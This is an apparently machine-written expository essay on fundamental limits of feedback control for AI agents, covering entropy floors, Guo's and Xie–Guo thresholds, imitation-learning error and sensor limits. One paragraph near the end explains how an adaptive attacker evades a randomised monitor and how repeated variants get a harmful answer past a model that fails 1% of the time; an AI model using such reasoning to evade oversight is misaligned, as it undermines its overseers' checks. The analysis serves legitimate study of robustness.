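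We also have to check whether the claim fixes the plant before or after the controller. In Ho's example, for every controller there is some plant on which the deviation reaches 4. But no single plant forces that deviation on every controller, since a designer who knew $a$ could hold it to 1. This kind of limit comes from missing information about the plant, so it weakens when the controller starts with more. A pretrained model may already encode that $a$ is positive, for example, and the theorem then applies only to the plants that are still possible. A stronger kind of limit fixes the plant and the statistics of the disturbance, and holds even for a controller designed with full knowledge of both.

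### The entropy floor

Suppose the error at step $k$ is $e_k = d_k + z_k$, where $d_k$ is the disturbance and $z_k$ is the combined effect of the controller's actions. If actions take at least one step to have an effect, $z_k$ depends only on the past. Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, use this to derive a lower bound on the error for every causal controller. Their derivation uses differential entropy, $h$, which measures in bits how widely a random quantity spreads. Doubling the quantity adds one bit, and adding a constant leaves the entropy unchanged. On average, learning something related to the quantity can lower its entropy but never raise it.

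Suppose we know the starting state and all past disturbances. We can then run the loop forward on paper and calculate every past error and action, so $z_k$ is a known constant. If the controller randomises, we include its past coin flips in what we know. Therefore

$$h(e_k) \;\ge\; h(e_k \mid \text{past}) = h(d_k + z_k \mid \text{past}) = h(d_k \mid \text{past})$$

The error is at least as uncertain as the disturbance is to someone who knows the whole past. A quantity with a given entropy can't have an arbitrarily small standard deviation, and the smallest possible value belongs to the Gaussian distribution. This gives

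$$\sigma(e_k) \;\ge\; \frac{2^{\,h(d_k \mid \text{past})}}{\sqrt{2\pi \mathrm{e}}}$$

where $\mathrm{e}$ is 2.718. The right-hand side does not depend on the controller, so a neural network of any size faces the same floor as a simple linear filter.

For example, suppose that each disturbance is 0.9 times the previous one plus a fresh Gaussian shock, called the innovation, with variance 1. The disturbance has a variance of $1/(1 - 0.81) \approx 5.26$ and a standard deviation of about 2.29. Given the past, only the innovation is uncertain, so the floor is 1. A controller that knows the plant can reach this floor by working out the last disturbance and cancelling 0.9 times its value, and a more capable agent can't do any better. If an action takes two steps to have an effect, the last usable observation is one step older, and the floor rises to $\sqrt{1.81} \approx 1.35$.

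If the disturbances are independent Gaussian shocks, the past gives no information about the next one. So no causal controller can do better than doing nothing, which extends Bode's conclusion about linear controllers.

Fang and Zhu's proof assumes only that the loop takes at least one step to respond, that the disturbance is independent of the initial state, and that the controller can't change the disturbance. The last assumption excludes an agent that stops the boiler from drifting instead of correcting the water temperature. The plant can be nonlinear, and the disturbance can have any distribution. For disturbances that aren't Gaussian, the floor may be lower than any error a controller can achieve. If the innovations are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the formula gives 0.48, but no controller can get below 0.58, the standard deviation of the innovations. The paper also has a similar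 bound for the largest error, which in this case gives exactly 1.

An unstable linear plant raises the floor on the error. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Fang and Zhu, 2020) defines the error as the plant's total input, which is the control signal plus the disturbance. For every causal controller that keeps the plant stable, the floor on this error is multiplied by the product of the magnitudes of the plant's unstable poles. The levitation rig's unstable pole has magnitude 1.22, so its floor is 22% higher. Bode's integral gives the same factor for linear controllers.

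The link between sensor and controller can further limit how much the controller suppresses disturbances. *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback*, by Martins and Dahleh, considers a linear plant with Gaussian disturbances, whose measurements reach the controller through a channel with a limited number of bits per step. The controller needs $\log_2|p|$ bits per step for each unstable pole $p$ to stabilize the plant, and can use only the remaining bits to suppress disturbances. With 1 bit per step, the levitation rig uses 0.29 bits for stability. The other 0.71 bits would let the controller halve disturbances over at most 71% of the frequency range. The bound holds for any causal way of encoding the measurements and choosing the actions, subject to some technical conditions on memory.

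### Plants that grow too fast to learn

For some plants, ignorance prevents control altogether. Guo's first example is

$$y_{t+1} = \theta f(y_t) + u_t + w_{t+1}$$

The function $f$ is known and grows like $y^b$ for large $y$. The number $\theta$ is unknown, and the noise $w$ is Gaussian. Without noise, control would be easy for any $b$, because one observation would reveal $\theta$. With noise, a controller that estimates $\theta$ by least squares and cancels $\theta f(y_t)$ keeps the output stable if $b$ is below 4. If $b$ is 4 or more, the output has a positive probability of growing without limit, faster than exponentially, under every feedback law.

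A rough calculation, which is not Guo's proof, explains the number 4. After the controller has seen how the plant responds to an output of size $y_{t-1}$, its estimate of $\theta$ is off by about $1/y_{t-1}^b$, because a larger signal makes the noise matter less. When it tries to cancel $\theta y_t^b$, it therefore leaves an error of about

$$y_{t+1} \approx \left(\frac{y_t}{y_{t-1}}\right)^b$$

Suppose noise produces outputs of 10 and then 100. With $b = 3$, the next outputs are about 1,000, 1,000 and 1, so the output is small again. With $b = 4$, they are about $10^4$, $10^8$ and $10^{16}$. The controller's estimate of $\theta$ becomes more accurate at every step, but the plant magnifies the remaining error faster than the estimate improves. Guo points out that the system can become unstable even though the estimates converge to the true value.

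With more unknown numbers, control fails at lower growth rates. For a plant with the terms $\theta_1 y^{b_1} + \theta_2 y^{b_2}$, where $b_1 > b_2$ and both coefficients are unknown, Guo gives the polynomial

$$P(z) = z^3 - b_1 z^2 + (b_1 - b_2) z + b_2$$

If $P(z)$ is negative for some $z$ between 1 and $b_1$, no feedback law can keep the mean squared output bounded. A cubic term alone is controllable because its exponent, 3, is less than 4. If the plant also has a quadratic term with an unknown coefficient, the polynomial is $z^3 - 3z^2 + z + 2$, which is negative at $z = 1.8$, so every feedback law fails. With enough unknown coefficients, any growth faster than linear can make the plant impossible for any feedback law to stabilize.

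A controller can also fail because it observes too rarely. Guo considers a continuous process $\dot{x} = f(x) + u$ that the controller observes only every $h$ seconds, holding its action constant in between. The function $f$ is unknown, but its size is at most $L|x| + c$. If $Lh$ exceeds 7.53, every control law has some $f$ for which the state grows without limit. *An impossibility theorem on sampled-data feedback of uncertain nonlinear systems* (Ren and Guo, 2005) lowers this constant to about 4.757. If $Lh$ is below $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, some law can stabilise every such plant. These results don't settle the cases between 1.39 and 4.757. With $L = 1$ per second, for example, a suitable controller can stabilise every such plant if it observes every 1.3 seconds, but no controller can if it observes every 5 seconds. A language-model agent that needs several seconds to choose each action faces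 a similar constraint when it controls a fast process.

### How an adversary defeats any feedback law

In the examples with $\theta$, the controller at least knows the form of the plant. Guo also considers the plant

$$y_{t+1} = f(y_t) + u_t + w_{t+1}$$

in which the whole function $f$ is unknown and the disturbances have some unknown bound. The only restriction is on how steep $f$ can be. For any two states $x$ and $y$, the values $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ may differ by roughly $L|x - y|$ plus a constant. The constant allows jumps of limited size, so $L$ is the slope over long distances. There is a feedback law that keeps every such plant bounded if and only if

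$$L < \tfrac{3}{2} + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.91$$

Xie and Guo proved this in 2000. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (Li and Shi, 2017) calls the number the Xie–Guo constant and extends the result to networks of such plants. If a network's controllers share all their information, the critical slope is the constant divided by the largest total weight of neighbours' influence on any one node. If that node has three neighbours of weight 1, the critical slope is about 0.97.

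Below the constant, the successful control law in Guo's survey predicts the plant's response from the most similar state already visited. It cancels the predicted response and, when the current state is far from all earlier ones, aims for the middle of the range visited so far. Its prediction is off by at most about $L$ times the distance between the current state and the nearest earlier one. If this distance is large, the error can send the plant to another unfamiliar state, where the next prediction may be worse.

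An adversary can exploit this against any law when $L$ is large enough. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, describes the method as a game:

- The law chooses its action in the current state. The adversary then chooses the plant's response, which together with the action determines the next state.
- The adversary can choose any response that respects the limit on steepness when compared with all the earlier responses. It picks responses that keep sending the plant to unfamiliar states, and it wins if the states grow without limit.
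- After the game, we have a list of visited states with a response for each. Because the responses respect the limit, we can draw one function through them, with small leftover differences counted as disturbances where necessary. That function is the plant.

The adversary can define the plant during the game because the controller is a fixed function of what it observes, so we can work out the whole game before the controller runs. When the controller then runs on the finished plant, it receives the same observations, takes the same actions and fails in the same way. The method works on any learning algorithm, because each algorithm's own behaviour determines the plant on which it fails.

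This guarantee is weaker for controllers that randomise. For each sequence of coin flips, some plant defeats the controller, but different sequences may require different plants. Ho's argument avoids this problem because the adversary needs only two options, and the average outcome over the two is bad for any action. Language-model agents usually choose their outputs partly at random, so applying the Xie–Guo constant to them would need an extra argument.

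Liu's main result extends the threshold to plants whose state is a list of $d$ numbers that can all affect each other. For each $d$ there is a critical slope $\Gamma_d$. A single feedback law, which doesn't need to know $L$, stabilises every plant with $L < \Gamma_d$. At or above $\Gamma_d$, every law has a plant on which the state grows without limit, even with no disturbances at all. In one dimension, $\Gamma_1$ is the Xie–Guo constant. In two dimensions, $\Gamma_2$ is at least 1.4, though its exact value is unknown. For large $d$,

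$$\Gamma_d \approx 1 + \frac{\ln d}{2d}$$

so the critical slope falls towards 1. It is below 1.141 with 100 dimensions and below 1.02 with 1,000.

A controller that does nothing already keeps the state bounded if the slope is below 1, because the plant then shrinks large deviations by itself. With 1,000 dimensions, even the best possible learning therefore extends the range of controllable slopes by less than 2%. This limit applies only if nothing is known about the plant except its steepness, so it doesn't rule out capable agents in complicated environments. Real environments have a lot of structure, and an agent that knows some of it faces a smaller class of plants, for which the threshold may be much higher. The theorem suggests that in high dimensions an agent has to rely mainly on such knowledge and can't learn an arbitrary plant from scratch while controlling it.

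### A limit that binds only some imitators

A theorem may hold for every training algorithm and still leave out many controllers. One example concerns imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. Small mistakes can take the policy into states that the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger mistakes. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the plant is stable by itself and under the expert's control.

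The theorem covers policies that choose actions as a smooth function of the current state. They can add random noise, but the distribution of the noise can't depend on the state. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be roughly the error that a good imitator makes on the expert's own states after $n$ demonstrations. For any algorithm that produces such a policy, there is some plant and expert for which the error over $H$ steps is at least proportional to

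$$1.05^H\,\varepsilon_n$$

up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. It makes no difference whether the algorithm copies the expert's actions directly or uses the demonstrations to infer a reward, as long as it can't try anything out on the plant.

Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a plant much like Ho's, $x_{t+1} = \xi\rho x_t + u_t$. The policy starts with a small error, and $\rho > 1$ is known, but the sign $\xi$ can be 1 or −1. Near zero, a smooth policy is roughly $u = kx$, so each step multiplies the error by $\rho + k$ or $-\rho + k$, depending on the sign. At least one of these factors is $\rho$ or more in magnitude, so the error grows exponentially on one of the two plants. The full proof uses plants that are stable by themselves. In that proof, the demonstrations show the expert's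 actions in only one direction, and every smooth extension of them to another direction destabilises one of two possible plants.

The simplified plant is easy to control once we drop any of the restrictions:

- A policy with memory can work out the sign from one step and then cancel the error completely.
- A policy that depends on time can alternate between $-\rho x$ and $+\rho x$, one of which has to be right.
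- A policy whose randomness depends on the state can choose between these two actions by coin flip. It has an even chance of removing the error at each step, although a wrong guess multiplies the error by $2\rho$.
- A policy that isn't smooth can switch between the two actions as the error moves through a series of ever narrower bands around zero.

Robotics researchers already use methods that break these restrictions. One is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state between them. Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on the stable plant from their proof. With ordinary copying, the policy's error when controlling the plant rose during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. A diffusion policy, which generates its actions from random noise, did better, and adding action chunking avoided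 the exponential growth in error. However, random actions did better than any of the trained policies, because this plant recovers from disturbances by itself.

Different data or knowledge can also remove the problem. If the demonstrations cover the states widely enough, for instance because the expert's actions are noisy, even a smooth, deterministic copy of the expert avoids exponential growth in error. An imitator given the plant's dynamics can be restricted to policies that keep the plant stable. The exponential error is therefore a limit on smooth policies combined with certain data, and better methods can avoid it.

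A second theorem in the paper has fewer exceptions. It applies to every imitator that learns only from demonstrations, including those with memory, which can adapt while they act. If the plant may be unstable without the expert, the error of any such imitator can grow like $2^H\varepsilon_n$, up to a fixed cap. The number of state dimensions the proof requires grows with the logarithm of $H$. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that practises on the plant before deployment.

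### Floors, thresholds and one conserved quantity

Most of these results are floors or thresholds:

| Result | Controllers covered | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bound of Fang and Zhu | All causal controllers | Floor on the error |
| Channel bound of Martins and Dahleh | Causal controllers that meet the memory conditions, on a linear plant | Floor set by the channel's bit rate |
| Ho's $1 + \Delta$ | All causal controllers | Floor on the worst deviation |
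| Guo's exponent 4, and the sampling results | All feedback laws | Thresholds |
| Xie–Guo constant and Liu's $\Gamma_d$ | All feedback laws without randomness | Thresholds |
| $1.05^H$ error of Simchowitz and colleagues | Smooth imitators without memory | Floor for a restricted class |

None of them forces an agent to do worse in one place in order to do better in another, and an agent far above a floor can improve everywhere at once.

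The entropy argument does contain a conservation law. If the controller doesn't randomise, the past determines $z_k$, and

$$h(e_k \mid \text{past}) = h(d_k \mid \text{past})$$

holds as an equation. Feedback can change how large the errors are and how predictable they are, but not how much uncertainty remains in each error once we know the past. This quantity is fixed separately at every step, so a controller can't reduce it at one step by accepting more at another. The equation alone therefore doesn't produce a waterbed effect.

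A tradeoff appears when we sort the errors by frequency. For a linear plant with unstable poles $p_i$ and Gaussian disturbances, Martins and Dahleh use entropy to prove that any causal controller that keeps the plant stable satisfies

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \ln S(\omega)\,d\omega \;\ge\; \sum_i \ln|p_i|$$

Here $S(\omega)$ compares the typical size of the error at frequency $\omega$ with that of the disturbance, so it is meaningful for nonlinear controllers too. This form assumes that the signals' statistics don't change over time, which may not hold while a controller is still learning, but the paper also proves a more general version without that assumption.

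Bode's equation has become an inequality. One reason is that a nonlinear controller usually makes the errors non-Gaussian, and non-Gaussian errors have more power than Gaussian errors with the same entropy. A nonlinear or learning controller can therefore have a total above the minimum, and a better design could then reduce the errors at some frequencies without increasing them at others. The tradeoff is unavoidable only for a controller that has already reached the minimum total.

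## Fixing the plant when an agent can change its surroundings

Given Stein's estimate of human reflexes, a person balancing a 15-centimetre pencil on a fingertip must amplify some disturbances at least 7.6-fold. Taping the pencil to the top of a metre-long stick lowers the minimum to 2.2-fold. Bode's law holds in both cases, but the longer stick is a different plant, with a slower unstable pole and a smaller Bode integral. A limit on every controller applies to a given plant or class of plants, so an agent that can change the plant can escape the limit without contradicting the theorem.

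Engineers routinely change the plant as part of design. Skogestad (1996), in *A Procedure for SISO Controllability Analysis*, defines a plant as controllable if some controller can keep its outputs within acceptable bounds despite the expected disturbances. Controllability depends on the plant alone, so if no controller is good enough, the engineer has to change something else. The paper's options include moving or adding sensors and actuators, adding equipment that dampens disturbances, and changing the control objectives. In the shower example, a mixing tank between the boiler and the tap that held ten seconds' worth of water would shrink the ten-second temperature swings to about a sixth of their size, even if nobody touched the tap. Engineers usually make such changes before the controller starts running, but an AI agent may make them in the middle of a task.

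### Writing down the plant

In reinforcement learning, the standard formal version of a plant is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that the earlier history makes no difference once we know the current state. In a partially observed Markov decision process, the agent sees only an observation whose probabilities depend on the state, and it bases each action on its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses this definition for language-model agents. The rule that turns histories into actions is the controller, the reward defines the task, and the rest is the plant. A claim about every controller covers every such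 rule for a fixed plant and task.

For a robot policy, the plant includes the robot's body, motors and cameras, and the room it is in. For a game-playing policy, it includes the game program and the opponent. If the opponent learns, its learning rule is part of the plant, and what it has learned so far is part of the state. The plant includes the program as it actually runs, so a bug that awards free points is part of the plant even if it breaks the rules of the game.

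*Agent Lightning* (2025) treats a language-model agent's whole model input as the observation and the whole output of one call as a single action. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the actions include tool calls and code. The plant then contains the tools, the files, the websites and the people who reply.

The agent's memory could be part of the plant or part of the controller. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, treat the text in the model's input as the state of the system and the model as its regulator. If that text and the rule for updating it belong to the plant, a limit on every controller applies only to models that use this memory, and a better harness might avoid it. If the harness is part of the controller, the limit applies to every harness too.

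### How a sensor limits every policy

A robot can't avoid an obstacle that its sensors don't reveal, except by luck. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) use this idea to derive an upper limit on the average reward of any policy, whatever the size of its neural network. They model the plant as a partially observed process with known probabilities, where each reward lies between 0 and 1.

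When the policy makes only one decision, the limit depends on two numbers. The first, $R_0$, is the best average reward of a policy that ignores the sensor. The second, $I$, is the mutual information between observation and state, which is the average number of bits the sensor reveals about the state. The proof also needs a measure of how different two success rates $p$ and $q$ are:

$$d(p\,\|\,q) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

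Any policy whose average reward $R$ is above $R_0$ then satisfies

$$d(R\,\|\,R_0) \le I$$

The proof compares the real sensor with a disconnected one, which gives the same readings equally often but at random, regardless of the state:

- With the disconnected sensor, the readings are useless, so no policy earns more than $R_0$ on average.
- $I$ measures how much the combinations of state and reading differ, statistically, between the two sensors.
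- The policy turns readings into actions, and the actions and states determine the rewards. Processing data can never make two sources easier to tell apart, so the average rewards with the two sensors can differ by at most $I$, as measured by $d$.

Suppose a ball falls to the left or right with equal probability, and the robot earns a reward of 1 by moving to the correct side. Without a sensor, it earns 0.5 on average. A sensor that is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits, which gives a limit of exactly 0.8, and the robot reaches it by following the sensor. A sensor that provides only 0.1 bits gives a limit of 0.68. But if the ball falls to the left 90% of the time, the same 0.1 bits give a limit of 0.99, because a robot that always moves left already earns 0.9. The limit depends on the task as well as the sensor.

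For a task with $T$ steps, Majumdar and colleagues work backwards from the last step. Let $B(q, I)$ be the largest $p$ for which $d(p\,\|\,q) \le I$. For each possible sequence of earlier actions, the algorithm calculates how likely each state would be at step $t$ and how many bits $I_t$ the sensor would reveal about it. The limit on the total reward from step $t$ onwards is

$$\bar R_t = (T-t)\; B\!\left(\frac{\max_a\left(\mathbb{E}[r_t] + \bar R_{t+1}\right)}{T-t},\; I_t\right)$$

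The maximum limits how well a policy can do if it ignores the current observation but uses all later ones, and $B$ adds the most that the current observation could contribute. Dividing by $T-t$ keeps the average reward per step between 0 and 1. The algorithm must go through every sequence of actions, which becomes impractical for long tasks. With ten actions, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and $10^{20}$ of twenty.

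In one example, a robot has five steps to reach a goal without falling into lava. Moving left once and then right twice reaches the goal from every starting position, so a robot without a sensor can earn 3.425 on average. When the sensor's readings are random, the algorithm gives a limit of 3.5, which is close to the true value. A perfect sensor would raise the best possible average only to 4.1.

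In a harder example, a robot has to pass six randomly placed pillars. It takes noisy distance measurements along several rays and picks one of ten fixed paths. The reward is 1 if it hits nothing. Majumdar and colleagues calculate that no policy using five rays can succeed more than 79% of the time, a limit they estimated from random samples with 95% confidence. A neural network using 50 rays succeeded about 86% of the time, so a better policy alone could not bring the five-ray robot up to that level.

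The limit can be very loose when feedback works well. Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, attribute this to the earlier method's calculating $I_t$ from the states the plant would reach without feedback. A good controller keeps the state within a narrow range, where a noisy sensor reveals less. In their simplest example, the state would have a standard deviation of about 0.32 without control, so a sensor with a noise of 0.1 would reveal about 1.7 bits per step. If control reduced the standard deviation to 0.1, the same sensor would reveal only 0.5 bits.

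The new method searches for a cost that is consistent with the information available to a controller that achieves it. It gives a lower bound on the cost of every causal controller, and it allows continuous actions and unbounded costs. For a simulated car following a figure-eight, the bound with the most accurate sensor was about 10% of the cost of a good conventional controller. Calculating the bound from the uncontrolled states gave a negative number, which sets no useful limit. The best possible cost lies between the 10% bound and the conventional controller's cost, so this calculation doesn't establish how much a better policy could gain.

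### Additions that change the plant

A calculator or a notebook doesn't change a limit on every causal controller, because the limit already allows any function of the past observations and these tools only help the agent compute one. (If the plant includes the agent's response time, faster computation may help by shortening the delay.) A search engine or an extra camera can change the limit because it provides new observations. For example, the five-ray robot could escape its 79% limit by fitting a better sensor.

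New actions can also raise a limit. Wang and colleagues apply the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety to agents with tools. Suppose a machine can develop eight faults, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each fault. An agent with two responses can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below four. With two more tools that each add a response, the minimum falls to two. Wang and colleagues note that the ability to combine tools also matters, because a combination can act as a new response.

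Slowing a task down can make an unsolvable control problem solvable. In Guo's sampling problem, no controller can stabilise every plant with a steepness of 1 per second if it observes only every 5 seconds. If the agent can run the process at a quarter of its speed, the steepness falls to 0.25 per second. The product of steepness and interval is then 1.25, and a suitable controller can stabilise every such plant when that product is below 1.39. Asking a person for help may give the agent both information and actions that it lacks.

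An agent may also avoid the difficult part of a task. The robot among the pillars must choose one of ten paths, and its reward depends only on not hitting anything. If it could also stay still, it would earn the full reward without a sensor. The designer could prevent this by rewarding only safe arrival, but that would be a different task with a different limit.

### Chaos and the pinball debate

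A debate about whether chaos limits superintelligence used pinball as its example. Imagine a ball bouncing without friction between three round bumpers, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm apart. Because the bumpers are curved, a small error in the ball's position grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An initial error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, grows to

$$5^{12} \times 10^{-10}\ \text{m} \approx 2.4\ \text{cm}$$

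after 12 bounces, which is larger than a bumper's radius. More intelligence doesn't help, because the problem is the precision of the launch and not the difficulty of the calculation. More precision helps very little. A launcher a billion times more precise would gain only about 13 bounces. One side concluded that there is a ceiling on skill in chaotic systems, even for an arbitrarily intelligent player.

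Critics replied that good pinball players don't need such predictions because they catch the ball on a flipper, aim for a ramp that returns it, and keep it away from the bumpers. Critics also cited fusion reactors, where fast feedback holds a chaotic plasma in place although nobody can predict its motion for long.

The calculation proves a limit for a plant in which the player launches the ball and then can't touch it. If the player could also observe the ball and nudge it after each bounce, a one-millimetre error would grow to about 5 mm before the next correction, so atomic precision would no longer be necessary. The limit would instead be the rate of information, because correcting a fivefold growth in error takes at least $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits per bounce. The nudges would also have to be strong enough and arrive in time.

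The critics are right that a limit on prediction doesn't by itself imply a limit on achievement. But an agent can avoid chaos only if the plant offers another way to earn the reward. An agent that has to predict where an untouched ball will be after 20 bounces can't avoid it. Keeping control of a chaotic system also requires continued access to it, and other agents with fast feedback of their own may cancel a small intervention.

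### Three ways to draw the boundary

The simplest approach is to freeze the tool set. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, do this for agents that control physical systems. They describe five levels of agency, from a fixed policy at the lowest to agents that can also adapt their parameters, choose between tools, rearrange their workflow and, at the highest level, revise their goals. But the tool library stays the same after deployment.

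This makes it possible to prove definite results. Eslami and Yu derive a "stability budget", in which adaptation, delays and switching between strategies all use up the same safety margin. The budget is only a sufficient condition for stability, not a conservation law, so an agent that exceeds it isn't necessarily unstable. In one simulation, the theory guaranteed stability if the agent averaged at least 1.30 seconds between switches, but the system stayed stable down to about 1.2 seconds.

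A limit that holds for a fixed set of tools may not hold once the agent gets a new one. Fixing the set also barely restricts the agent if one of the tools is a computer with internet access, since the agent can use it to write programs, buy equipment or hire people.

A more general approach is to include in the plant every modification the agent could make. The state then records which sensors and tools exist, and the actions include building or buying more. This larger plant is fixed, so theorems that cover every controller also apply to open-ended agents. But the limit is usually weaker, because extra options can't lower the best achievable reward and may raise it. Suppose the robot with five rays can give up 0.03 in reward to get the 50-ray sensor. It can then earn about 0.83, so 0.79 is no longer a limit. If it had to give up more than about 0.07, getting the sensor for this network wouldn't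 take it past the old limit. This also suggests that a limit on the original plant can give a capable agent a reason to change that plant.

The larger plant is also hard to specify. Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm needs the probability of every observation and a finite list of actions, and nobody can write these down for everything an agent might do on the internet. If the description leaves out a way to modify the surroundings, the limit may not hold for an agent that finds it.

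A third approach bounds physical resources, such as energy, actuator strength or total information flow, instead of listing modifications. One example is the earlier threshold $U/a$, beyond which no push of strength $U$ can stop a deviation that grows at rate $a$. This threshold holds for any combination of tools, as long as their total push stays below $U$ and they don't change $a$.

Physical limits apply to the most agents but often restrict them very little. In the ball example, one full bit of sensor information about the ball's side is enough for a perfect score, and an ordinary camera can easily provide that. Resources can also become more plentiful. *Sensing-Limited Control of Noiseless Linear Systems Under Nonlinear Observations* (2026) notes that better infrastructure has made limits on data transmission less important in many applications, and studies how much information the sensors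 themselves must provide.

Some physical limits matter in practice. A signal takes about 1.3 seconds to travel between the Earth and the Moon, so a controller on Earth sees the result of a command to a lunar rover at least 2.6 seconds later. By Skogestad's rule for delays, feedback can work well only for disturbances slower than about 0.4 radians per second. No tool on Earth can shorten this delay, but if the agent can install a controller on the rover, that controller avoids it. Even this limit therefore depends on where the controller is allowed to run.

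A claim about every possible agent therefore needs the second or third boundary. A limit for a fixed tool set is often much more informative about a particular product, but it may not apply to later versions of that product.

### Training and deployment are separate loops

A trained agent is part of two feedback loops. In deployment, the policy is the controller and its surroundings are the plant. In training, the controller is the training algorithm, which uses scores to adjust the model's weights, so the model is part of the plant.

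Majumdar and colleagues' limits apply to the deployment loop, however the policy was trained. In their pillar experiments, the training data included how close each path came to the nearest pillar, which the robot could not measure exactly when choosing a path. The trained networks still scored below the limits. Extra information during training can produce a better policy, but it can't add information to the sensor readings the policy later receives.

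Limits on training don't automatically apply to deployment either. The exponential error that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for smooth imitators limits learning from demonstrations, but a good policy for the same plant may still exist. Likewise, if developers fix one failure and find another in the next version, the repeated adjustment happens in the training loop, so Bode's integral for the deployed agent wouldn't explain it, even if the agent met all the integral's premises.

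The two loops may also have different surroundings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a language model can act as the agent, the environment or both. If a model simulates users during training, a limit calculated for those simulated users may not hold for real ones. If an agent keeps learning after deployment, that learning is part of the deployed controller, as in Guo's definition of a feedback law.

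## Fixing the disturbances and what the agent can know about them

In the loop behind the entropy floor, each error is the disturbance plus the effect of earlier actions. A controller makes no errors if the disturbance always follows a sequence the controller has stored, but if the disturbance can be anything, no controller can guarantee any bound on the error. To get an informative limit, we have to state which disturbances can occur, and the size of the limit depends on that choice. If the disturbance can jump anywhere between −1 and 1 at each step, no controller can guarantee an error below 1. If it can change by at most 0.1 per step, a controller that cancels the disturbance's previous value guarantees an error of at most 0.1 after the first step.

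The stated set is the disturbance class, and a single policy has to handle every disturbance in it. The smallest error bound that a policy can guarantee can only rise or stay the same when disturbances are added to the class, and can only fall or stay the same when the agent is told more about which disturbance has occurred. A claim about every possible agent therefore has to specify both the class and what the agent can observe about the disturbance.

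### Candidate classes for AI agents

Even a simulated robot task allows many classes of disturbance. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than sixty tasks in which a disturbance can alter what the agent observes, the reward it receives, the action it takes or the environment itself. The disturbance may be random noise, deliberate interference within a prescribed set, a change to the robot's own body (such as a longer torso) or a change in its surroundings (such as wind). It can occur at every step or once per episode. Two policies that are both called "robust" may therefore be robust to entirely different disturbances.

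For AI agents in general, five classes come up often, and they support different kinds of limit:

| Disturbance class | What the claim has to fix | Limit it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The probability distribution | Floor on the average error |
| Changed environments | The set of possible changes, and whether the agent learns which one occurred | Floor or threshold caused by missing information |
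| Reworded inputs | The meaning | None, if every wording still conveys the meaning |
| Users with hidden intentions | How often each kind of user makes each request | Floor on two error rates added together |
| Adversaries who adapt | The moves open to them, and what they see before moving | Floor on the worst case |

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 language models on general-assistant and customer-service tasks under three of these kinds of disturbance. They made tools fail at random, changed the format of data and the names of tool parameters, and reworded the instructions with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy under the first two. The models still differed in how well they handled rewording, and the newest ones were only modestly better at it.

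The good result for tool failures applies to mild ones. The test software starts a fault in 20% of tool calls, then retries up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.105$, so about 2% of calls end in an error. A model that handles these errors may still fail when a service is down for an hour.

Not every agent has to lose accuracy under rewording. If each new wording preserves the meaning, a policy that recovers the meaning can treat all the wordings alike and lose no accuracy. The loss that Rabanser and colleagues found is therefore specific to the models they tested.

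Hidden intentions are different, because two users can send identical text for opposite reasons. They are also hard to test fairly. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) points out that if researchers collect benign and malicious requests separately, the malicious ones may be more technical or more specific. A model could then pass the test by reacting to vocabulary that real attackers would avoid. The benchmark instead uses benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task, with the same topic and level of detail. Models often changed their response to the ambiguous version after small changes in wording. Such changes are probably weak evidence of the user's intentions, so this instability is also more likely a weakness of the models than an unavoidable limit.

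Adaptive adversaries need the most careful definition. Suppose a monitor can inspect only one of two channels and picks it by coin flip. An attacker who has to choose a channel beforehand gets caught half the time, while an attacker who sees the result first can always avoid the monitor. The number of attempts also matters. If a model wrongly answers 1% of harmful requests, independently each time, an attacker who sends 100 variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Rabanser and colleagues left adversaries out of their tests, so their scores don't measure either effect.

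### What low regret requires of an agent

We can't list every change an environment might undergo, but a mathematical rule can describe a very broad class of them. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) describe the environment as a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable's probabilities depend only on its direct causes. A change in the environment is an intervention on this network. Their class contains every local intervention, which replaces a variable's value $v$ with $f(v)$ for some function $f$ that doesn't depend on the other variables. Setting a variable to a constant, adding 5 to it and flipping a yes to a no are all local interventions. The class also contains mixtures, which choose among several local interventions with fixed probabilities.

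They measure the agent by its regret, which is how far its expected utility falls short of the best policy's after the same change. Their main theorem is that if an agent has low regret under every change in the class, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. When the regret is small, the model's error is at most proportional to it, and when the regret is zero, the model is exact for all variables that influence the utility.

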